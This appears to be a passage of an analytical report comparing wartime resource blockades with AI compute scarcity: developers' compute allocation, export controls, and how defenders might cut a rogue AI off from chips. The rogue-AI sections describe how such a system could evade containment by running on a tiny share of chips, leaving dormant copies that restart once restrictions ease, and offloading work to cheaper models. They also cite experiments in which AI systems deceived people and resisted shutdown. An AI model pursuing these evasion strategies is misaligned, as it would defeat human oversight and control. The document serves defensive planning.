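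We can't tell how much of the decline the loss of Russian gas caused. German manufacturers also face Chinese competition, American tariffs and weak demand abroad, and the economy had been stagnating since 2019. If expensive gas is a large part of why the stagnation has continued, the eventual cost could exceed the 3% that Bachmann and colleagues gave as their upper limit for the first year. It could also exceed 3% if chemical plant closures slowly drove away the firms that buy from them. The production figures for 2022 and 2023 show no sign of that, but they cover too short a period to rule it out.

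### Another energy shock in 2026

The war in Iran disrupted energy markets again in 2026. Destatis' *Producer prices in September 2026* (2026) reports that German producer prices were 6.7% higher than a year before, the largest annual rise since March 2023. The modest fall in production by July fits the view that a rich economy can absorb an energy shock, but it doesn't really test the 2022 forecast. In 2022 Germany lost a known quantity of one fuel from one supplier, while the 2026 figures don't show how much fuel German industry had to do without or separate the war's effect on prices from other causes.

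## AI developers short of computing power

AI developers can reallocate computing power more easily than Germany could reallocate gas, because the same chip can answer users' questions in the afternoon and run an experiment overnight. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Developers use it to run finished models for users, test new methods, and carry out the final training run that produces each model they release.

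### Where the compute goes

Final training runs account for a small share of what AI developers spend on computing power for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu could make the same estimate for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both published their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

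Serving users takes a growing share of compute. OpenAI's total spending on rented compute was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and users in 2025. The next table combines these figures with Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, which come from press reports. The amounts for serving OpenAI's users are the total minus research spending.

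| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving users | Final runs as a share of research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | about $7 billion | not known |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | not known |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | not estimated | 22.6% |
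| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | not estimated | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models. Without those models, the figure would be about 12%.

A newer use of computing power is running AI systems that do research work. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not say how large the share had become (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

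How much computing power a developer can lose depends on what it is trying to protect. In 2024, final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending, so in the threshold model OpenAI could have lost 93% of its supply and still completed those runs. If it had wanted to protect all its research, the critical share would have been 74%, and it could have lost only about a quarter. The 93% figure is misleading over periods longer than a few months, because developers need experiments to decide what to train next. A developer that gave up experiments would be like the German air force in 1944, which kept its squadrons flying for a while by closing the flying schools.

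### What developers postpone

Developers can restrict their users within hours. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models, and OpenAI released its new GPT-4.5 to its most expensive subscription tier first. A month later it limited how many images people could make with ChatGPT. In 2026 Anthropic capped usage during peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and it schedules training around those hours to reduce costs. A developer loses very little by moving training to a quieter time.

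Turning users away is more expensive, because they can move to a competitor. When Anthropic capped usage, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Customers lost this way would have helped to pay for the next chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's success depends on access to compute. For a company that needs the revenue, serving users can therefore be a low priority for a few weeks, but then it becomes critical. A government that paid for the chips itself could ignore the lost revenue.

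Final training runs can shrink too. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although its research spending was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had found a more productive way to use compute late in training but, under pressure from competitors, did not take the time to scale it up. So lack of time probably mattered at least as much as lack of chips. Experiments that developers shrink or drop are much harder to document, because companies rarely announce such cuts.

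These developers ran short without anyone cutting off their supplies. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but the company ran short because demand grew faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports the same pattern across the industry.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip with slower connections to other chips, but a new rule stopped those sales a year later. In 2025 the government blocked the H20, another chip designed to comply, then allowed it again within months. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case, but still barred Nvidia's newest chips. The controls also cover chipmaking machines, which limits what Chinese factories can produce.

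Chinese developers say the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Yet the performance gap is small. According to Epoch AI, the best models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by four months in June 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Chinese developers make the strongest of these downloadable models, but the lag is still only a rough guide to China's position.

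A four-month lag does not mean that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. Russia's rising weapons output was hard to interpret for the same reason. Matching another developer's advances also costs less than making them first. MiniMax and Z.ai spent between a thirty-fifth and a twentieth as much as OpenAI on research compute, but they are small companies and might have spent far less even if they could have bought any chips they wanted.

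Besides reallocating, Chinese developers keep up partly by using smuggled chips and renting chips in other countries, so the controls cut off less of their supply. MiniMax did all its research on rented compute, and Z.ai seems to have done most of its own that way, but their spending figures do not show where the rented machines were.

Domestic chips are a substitute, though not always a good one. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, ran into repeated technical problems and had to delay the release. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model, which is easier. DeepSeek thus combined substitution with reallocation, since using Huawei chips to run the model freed scarce Nvidia chips for training.

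Developers can also run fewer experiments by learning from others. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with its model Claude to train on them, a method called distillation. Britain did something similar in the Second World War when it imported finished aluminium instead of bauxite. Distillation works only while another developer does the computing-heavy work and can be copied, so it helps a developer follow the leaders much more than overtake them.

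There is little direct evidence of reallocation inside Chinese companies. If these companies were cutting experiments to protect final training runs, those runs should take a larger share of research compute than they do at OpenAI. That is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai. A larger share could also have another explanation, since a company that copies its rivals would need fewer experiments even with plenty of chips.

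### Can researchers replace chips?

If extra thought can take the place of experiments, a developer short of chips can protect its research by hiring people or by using its AI systems as researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They were mainly interested in whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves faster and faster without any more chips. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

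Ȧ = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of current algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour. F combines K and L in the constant-elasticity formula used earlier for gas. θ is a scale constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

Suppose an AI system can do everything a human researcher can. L then includes every copy that the developer can afford to run, and better algorithms make each copy cheaper, so L grows with A. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, determines how much this helps:

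- If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier research suggests is possible.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on F however many researchers there are. Progress can then explode only if φ itself is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough.

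They estimate σ, the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is 2.58, assuming that developers choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff. A value this high would make compute and labour very good substitutes.

Their second version replaces K with the number of experiments a developer can run at close to the size of its largest models. This number is research compute divided by the compute used for training, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

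The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers depends on whether a researcher is assumed to need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments. As an invented example, suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a developer with a fixed staff buys six times as much compute. Under the first assumption, the developer has responded strongly to a lower price, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. But suppose its largest models have also become six times bigger. Each full-size experiment now needs six times the compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much. Under the second assumption, the developer has not responded to this higher price, because it still runs as many experiments as before, which implies an elasticity of zero.

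Which estimate is right cannot be determined from the data. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company and year. The number of large experiments in their data therefore never changes, so the second estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. They acknowledge that this could make it "badly wrong". The ratio seems to vary, since OpenAI's final runs and its research spending moved in opposite directions between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

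The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices, and another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which by their own conditions would put the first version on the same side as the second. Both also worked on the 2026 review by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

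### The replies

Before that paper appeared, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had argued that chips would probably not hold back the early stages of such an explosion. Forethought, a research organisation, was responding to Epoch AI, which had used an elasticity of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. An elasticity below 1 limits how fast progress can go, however many researchers there are. Forethought calculates this limit assuming that compute and labour have equal weight. The last column below repeats the calculation with compute weighted at two-thirds, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model.

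| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed, equal weights | Maximum speed, compute weighted two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

Forethought thinks that unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, because they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and make every program run faster. It concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on intuition about a situation nobody has seen. In the last column, the result also depends on the weights nearly as much as on the elasticity.

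The weights matter even if the elasticity is exactly 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues report estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research effort, λ/(1 − φ), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). This return must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and its supply is fixed, the return falls to a third of those estimates, or 0.4 to 0.6.

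Forethought also answers the argument that progress in algorithms depends on large experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of nearly full-size experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments of a given size on the same chips.

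Epoch AI replies that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. If so, the steady progress of those years depended partly on growing compute, and it is weaker evidence of how researchers would fare without that growth. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but nobody has shown that this works for the most important discoveries.

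The dispute over the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff matters less than one might expect for a developer that is losing chips. Suppose compute has a weight of two-thirds in research, and the developer loses half of it but keeps all its staff. Research effort falls by 50% if the elasticity is zero and by 35% if it is 2.58. If the developer loses nine-tenths of its compute, research effort falls by 90% and 68% respectively. The elasticity made an enormous difference for German gas because gas was only 1% of national spending, whereas compute is most of the cost of AI research. AI researchers would make up for less of the lost compute than human researchers would, because they need chips to run on.

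### If an enemy destroys the chips

Some strategists think that the United States and China could deter each other from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by threatening to bomb each other's data centres. One simulation estimates how long such an attack would delay the target country. It forecasts each country's compute and the amount needed to train a superintelligent system, which falls each year as algorithms improve. It then removes some of the target's compute and calculates how much later that country would reach superintelligence. In the simulation, China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute, but its share falls to 9% by the time of the attack as the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and foreign rental.

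In the simulation, a single attack on data centres causes little delay, even if it destroys 90% of the country's compute. Bombing the few factories that make and package advanced chips causes a much longer delay, but only if it happens before most of the necessary chips are in use. The most severe version destroys both data centres and factories, then 90% of any new compute each month. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years, and the overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years.

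Most of this follows from how fast the supply of chips is growing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year. The next table assumes that a country's compute grows at that rate, that an attack destroys 90% of it, and that new chips keep arriving as planned.

| Time since the attack | Compute as a share of the original plan | Time behind the plan |
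|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.8 years |
| 1 year | 60% | 8 months |
| 2 years | 82% | 3 months |
| 3 years | 92% | 1 month |

If the attacker also blocks nine-tenths of the new chips, the country stays at 10% of its plan and 2.8 years behind. Repeated raids similarly kept the Leuna oil plant from recovering.

The defender can also reallocate. In one version of the simulation, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving compute, and of everything built later, to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and does only research. This nearly cancels the effect of an attack on data centres and factories. Suppose the leading developer had 20% of the country's compute before the attack and used half of it, 10% of the national total, for research. After the country loses 90% of its compute, nine-tenths of what is left comes to 9% of the old total, so the developer can do almost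 as much research as before. If all uses of compute had been cut equally, it would have had 1% for research. A weak attack could leave it with more research compute than it would have had without the attack.

This cushion exists because many chips are used for other work. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of the rest went to recommending videos, choosing advertisements or serving the customers of smaller companies. A government could take those chips, but it would have to make scattered data centres work together and shut down services that its economy depends on.

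The result therefore depends on a government willing to keep racing almost regardless of its losses. Private investors might stop paying for data centres that an enemy keeps bombing, and then replacements would not arrive on schedule unless the state paid. The simulation also leaves out attacks on power supplies and researchers, either of which could lengthen the delay.

The delay is also short because the simulation assumes that algorithms keep improving. If they improved threefold a year regardless of the loss of chips, permanently losing 90% of its compute would set a country back by only about 1.2 years instead of 2.8. In the simulation, losing compute does slow this progress, but with diminishing returns, so research continues on the surviving chips. If important discoveries require nearly full-size experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, progress would slow much more and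 the delay would be longer.

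## A rogue AI cut off from computing power

If an enemy destroyed a country's AI chips, the country would still have a government, factories and many thousands of people working to replace the chips. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside its developers' control and resists being stopped, might have none of these. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people and resisted shutdown, but no AI system is known to have kept itself running despite a sustained effort to cut off its computing power. Any estimate of how such a conflict would go therefore has to rest on the size of the chip supply and on comparisons with wars and sanctions.

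A rogue AI might be trying only to keep running, perhaps in enough copies to do a lot of work, or it might be trying to improve itself quickly, as developers improve their models. Running a finished model takes far less compute than developing a better one, so a cut in compute could stop the AI from improving itself quickly while hardly affecting its ability to keep running.

### How many chips it would need

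The minimum hardware needed to run one copy of the AI depends mainly on memory, because the chips have to hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit for comparing chips, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so the true number of chips could be several times higher or lower.

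Once the weights are loaded, the same chips can run many sessions at once, so each additional copy needs much less hardware than the first. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could support, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. With the most capable models, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so the chips could support about 33 million to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less computing power, they could support about 1.9 billion.

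The number of chips per agent depends on how many chips there will be. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Cuofano's *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025, a difference of roughly one quarter's growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

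If sales keep growing at that rate, the world's stock will be near 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and production between 2025 and 2027 will total about 140 million. On these figures, each agent running a leading model would need between one and four H100-equivalents. This conversion is rough because Li and Bye worked from memory-chip shipments rather than these growth rates.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue AI needs 10,000 H100s. Those chips could run about 2,400 to 12,000 copies, which would work as many hours as 10,000 to 50,000 people. They would be 0.05% of a world stock of 20 million, so in the threshold model the AI would face no shortage until defenders had denied it 99.95% of the stock. With a stock of 60 million, the figure would be 99.98%. A single copy on 13 chips could keep running until defenders had denied it more than 99.9999%.

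These shares are also shrinking. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents can grow even faster, because each unit of computing power can run more of them over time. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By the end of that year, a fixed number of copies would have needed less than a quarter of its former share.

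### The chips within reach

The 99.95% figure is misleading because it counts every AI chip in the world as available to the system. A rogue AI could not use a chip whose owner kept it out, just as Germany in 1944 could not use American oil. The relevant pool includes only the chips the system already holds or could buy or seize.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If those five companies kept the system out, the pool in the illustration would shrink from 20 million chips to at most 5.8 million. Other people are already using most of those. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand still outstrips supply.

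The next table shows how much the size of the pool matters if the system needs 10,000 chips.

| Chips the system holds or could obtain | Critical share | Share it can lose without a shortage | Chips it can lose without a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.05% | 99.95% | 19,990,000 |
| 5.8 million | 0.17% | 99.83% | 5,790,000 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 80% | 40,000 |
| 12,000 | 83% | 17% | 2,000 |
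| 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Nobody knows which row is realistic, since that depends on how capable the system is and how well the owners protect their machines. The owners could do a great deal to shrink the pool without switching anything off, because securing a chip keeps the system out while ordinary customers go on using it.

### Why it might be hard to starve

A rogue AI would need electricity, cooling and repairs for its chips, but it would have no population to feed or keep loyal. A long shortage would therefore not necessarily raise its requirements, whereas Germany's critical share rose during the First World War because munitions workers needed food.

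A rogue AI would also need only a small share of the computing power that so many others use. It could get by on what remained after an attack that would ruin most other users, much as the armies in Italy and Korea needed only a small fraction of what their supply routes could carry. Defenders would have to control nearly every chip within the AI's reach, and a few careless owners could undo their work.

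A rogue AI could also cope with less computing power by doing less. If it lost half its chips, it could run half as many copies, or run them all more slowly, and choose which tasks to drop. A stored copy uses no computing power, and Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies that start running again once people relax their restrictions. Communist forces in South Vietnam could similarly put off a battle until they had the supplies for it.

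A rogue AI might save a lot of compute by handing its routine work to a model that needs less compute to run. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware can run 11 to 57 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the leading models. But such a model would be less capable and might not pursue the same goals, so the rogue AI would itself have to keep another AI under control.

All of this supports the claim that defenders would struggle to stop the last copy, but it is much weaker support for the claim that cutting off compute would achieve little. Below 10,000 chips, the system in the illustration does less work with every chip it loses. Gruetzemacher thinks defenders can accept a system surviving in a contained state, as long as it can't operate freely. Whether a few slow copies could still do great harm depends on how capable each one is, which is hard to judge from the number of chips.

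### Why it might be easy to starve

Olson's argument about wealthy countries depends on variety, but a rogue AI would need few kinds of input. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would depend on: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. In this account, a system would need all five to function globally, although some of them might be enough for it to survive in one place.

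Nothing can replace chips and electricity. A more efficient program needs fewer calculations, but a chip still has to carry them out. If they used power at the same rate as the largest known AI data centre, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 16 megawatts. That is a very small load for a national grid, but a data centre without power stops as soon as its backup supply runs out.

Compute can't be stored. If a chip sits idle today, its owner can't use those hours tomorrow. The German air force kept flying for months in 1944 on fuel it had saved, but an AI that lost its chips would have no such reserve. It would still have its weights, which hold the results of earlier training, but it would need chips to use them.

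A rogue AI with few chips may have little work it can drop. Germany could take nitrogen from farms, and an AI developer can turn away customers. But a rogue AI that needed all of its 10,000 chips for essential tasks would have a critical share of 100%, so it could not make up for lost chips by dropping less important work.

A rogue AI would also depend on people to make and maintain its hardware. Germany had its own workers to repair its oil plants, but the AI would need somebody else to replace failed chips, fix cooling systems and keep power stations running. New chips come from a few dozen advanced factories, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. No robots can yet run that whole supply chain without people. Until they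 can, a rogue AI that harmed the human economy badly enough would also destroy its own supplies.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even an AI far more capable than people would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. This is a good reply to anyone who treats such a system as all-powerful, but it shows only that the system would need chips. People would still have to keep chips away from it.

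### Dividing by different numbers

The arguments for resilience and for fragility both assume that a rogue AI's needs would be small, but they compare those needs with different totals. In the argument for resilience, the total is all the chips the AI could reach, so the critical share is near zero. In the argument for fragility, the total is the chips it already has, so the critical share is near 100%. The first total is the right one to use if the AI can quickly replace the chips it loses, and the second if it can't.

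A simple model shows how replacement changes the result. Suppose defenders remove a fraction r of the system's chips each month, and it gains g new ones. Its holding stops changing when the losses equal the gains, at

H = g / r.

If defenders remove half of a rogue AI's chips every month, an AI that needs 10,000 has to gain 5,000 a month to replace its losses. If it gains only 1,000 a month, its holding will settle at 2,000. If it gains none, a holding of 10,000 will take ten months to fall below the 13 chips that one copy needs. The starting size hardly matters, since doubling it adds only one month.

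Repetition mattered in the same way at the Leuna oil plant. A cloud company can cut off a rented server almost at once, so defenders could act much faster than the Allies, who took years to build up their bombing. But r can be high only if defenders know which chips the system is using. A small holding is therefore easy to cut off only once they have found it.

### Slowing self-improvement

A system trying to improve itself as fast as the leading developers do would need many more chips. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, if it runs at 40% of its rated speed. With 10,000 of them, one such run would take

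5 × 10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s and could finish the run in about three weeks. The latest models probably took more compute than Grok 4, since the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer also has to pay for the experiments that come before a final run, which cost OpenAI far more than its final runs in 2024.

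Spending gives a second estimate. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If all of that went on compute, at an assumed round figure of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, Anthropic was paying for about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If about 60% went to research and development, as in 2025, its research used about 1.4 million. That is 140 times as many as in the illustration, and as many as two data centres the size of New Carlisle would hold. Very few owners have that many chips, so defenders would have a short list of places to protect.

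The AI 2027 forecast suggests a similar gap between the compute needed to run a model and the compute needed to improve it. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its compute. Most of the rest would go to experiments, training and producing data. The forecast dates from 2025 and assumes large gains in efficiency, so its exact numbers deserve little confidence.

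But a million fast researchers might find improvements that take little compute, and cutting off chips would then do little to stop self-improvement. Whether they could depends on how well research labour can replace computing power, which the data on AI developers have not settled. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many agents working in parallel would greatly increase what AI can do, or that self-improvement will soon lead to very fast progress.

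Smaller improvements would be harder to prevent. A system could write itself better tools or adjust its existing weights without repeating a full training run. It could also adopt methods that other people publish, much as Chinese developers have kept close to American ones with fewer chips. Cutting off compute would therefore hinder a system trying to get ahead more than one trying to follow.

Delay also helps the defenders more here than it usually did in wartime. On current trends, the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. A rogue AI held to a fixed number of chips would fall further behind the developers every year, and the defenders could use the developers' newer models against it. The defenders would lose this advantage if the newer models were also out of control.

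### What a shutdown would cost everyone else

A broad shutdown of computing would hurt the people who ordered it, whereas a blockade mostly hurts the country under blockade. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for AI models' output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so many users would be short of compute even before a shutdown.

Society would also need chips for critical uses. Suppose these uses take 2 million of a stock of 20 million chips, while a rogue AI needs 10,000 and could reach any chip still running. To leave the AI short by switching chips off, defenders would have to leave fewer than 10,000 on, which is less than 0.5% of what society's critical uses need. Indiscriminate cuts do more harm to the side that needs more chips, which here is the defenders.

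Defenders could do much better by securing some machines first. If hospitals, utilities and other essential users could move to 2 million machines that the AI could not get into, defenders could switch off the other 18 million and keep every critical use running. Here the side imposing the cut would be doing the reallocating, and it would need a ranking of uses, a way to move the work, and confidence that the 2 million machines were secure. A government that waited until the emergency to start ranking uses would probably make many of the mistakes that German officials made with food in the First World War.

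How much people lost would also depend on what the defenders shut down. AI chips that choose advertisements or recommend videos could stay off for weeks without much harm. Hospitals and most firms depend more on ordinary computers, networks and electricity, so a shutdown of those would do far more damage. Gruetzemacher ranks the responses to a rogue AI in three classes with this in mind:

- Class 0 covers closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to a whole data centre.
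- Class 1 covers shutting down groups of data centres, parts of the network and autonomous robots.
- Class 2 covers shutting down power and production, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting supplies of medicine, food and water.

Gruetzemacher would reserve the last class for when humans were about to lose power over the world, and would have defenders keep each step in place until they had verified that it had worked. That could take a long time, and the harm to a city without networks or electricity would grow every day, while a dormant copy of the AI could wait without loss. In the world wars, time usually favoured the side imposing the blockade because its enemy's stocks ran down first, but in a broad shutdown the defenders' own stocks would run down.

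Lifting the measures too early could put everyone back where they started. Gruetzemacher thinks the surest remedy is to leave some measures in place indefinitely or to replace the computers and network equipment altogether, but considers this unlikely unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

### Three global options

The most detailed study of extreme measures is a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). It examines three ways the United States might act alone, on short notice and with worldwide effect, against a catastrophic AI that had spread around the world or was about to.

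The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then the chips might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack might stop the chips by cutting off electricity to them and to everyone else. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

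Vermeer adds that such an attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting the AI. That is hard to achieve against a system that needs few resources. If the AI had protected or backed-up machines, it might recover while people were still without power and communications.

The second option, shutting down the Internet, would aim to stop the system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The Internet has few central points to attack. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and satellite and private connections. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. Attacks on the systems that direct traffic might be more feasible, but a capable AI might find ways around them. Any of these measures would only contain the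 system. People would still have to remove it from the machines it was on, and coordinate that work without the Internet.

The last option is to use other AI programs. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue AI could not. This is the most direct form of input denial in the paper, though it would also deny those machines to their owners. The other type would search for the rogue AI and delete it. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather resources from scattered devices against resistance. But a program restricted enough to stay under human control might not be able to beat an unrestricted opponent, and an unrestricted program could become a second rogue AI.

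Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. Vermeer also concludes that existing methods may not work against a system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus mainly on prevention.

This pessimism applies to a narrow set of cases. Vermeer assumes a system that can survive without human maintainers, which removes a main reason to think it fragile. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or separating networks, because they lack global reach, but notes that they would probably be better where defenders can identify specific targets. The paper is therefore good evidence that the United States could not easily cut off a widespread system by acting alone, but much weaker evidence about an early, coordinated response to a system that still depended on a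 few sites.

### Preparing for an emergency

Governments do not seem to have made such preparations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

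The designers of the exercise had decided how far the agents would spread, so the participants' despair is little evidence of how likely such a spread is. Their difficulty in choosing a response is more informative. They favoured incompatible actions depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and could not sensibly cut off anyone's supplies until they knew who was responsible.

Barnett and colleagues propose one plan for governments that act only after AI has become very advanced and has done substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. They might switch the chips off completely, or allow approved work to continue if inspectors could reliably check what each chip was doing. Allowing approved work would spare many more ordinary users.

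Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready the necessary technology is. They see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting computing at the level of a whole data centre. They give their lowest rating to chips that can report their own location securely, and to monitoring or restricting consumer computers. The plan would ideally leave consumer computers alone, but they acknowledge that this may not be possible if capable models have already spread or dangerous activities need very little compute.

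On these ratings, governments could limit large training runs with methods that mostly exist already. They would find it much harder to stop a few copies of a finished model from running outside the big data centres. Better algorithms would make this even harder, because each improvement reduces the hardware that a copy needs. Barnett and colleagues therefore also propose banning some research on algorithms and preventing the release of the most capable models, since nobody can reliably recall a model once many people have copies.

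Some AI failures would not involve an opponent that adapts, such as automated systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene. For these, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge, designed so that a broken switch leaves the system disconnected. Governments could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty. Against a rogue AI that resists, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate steps that stay in force, because an automatic reset could restore its access to the chips.

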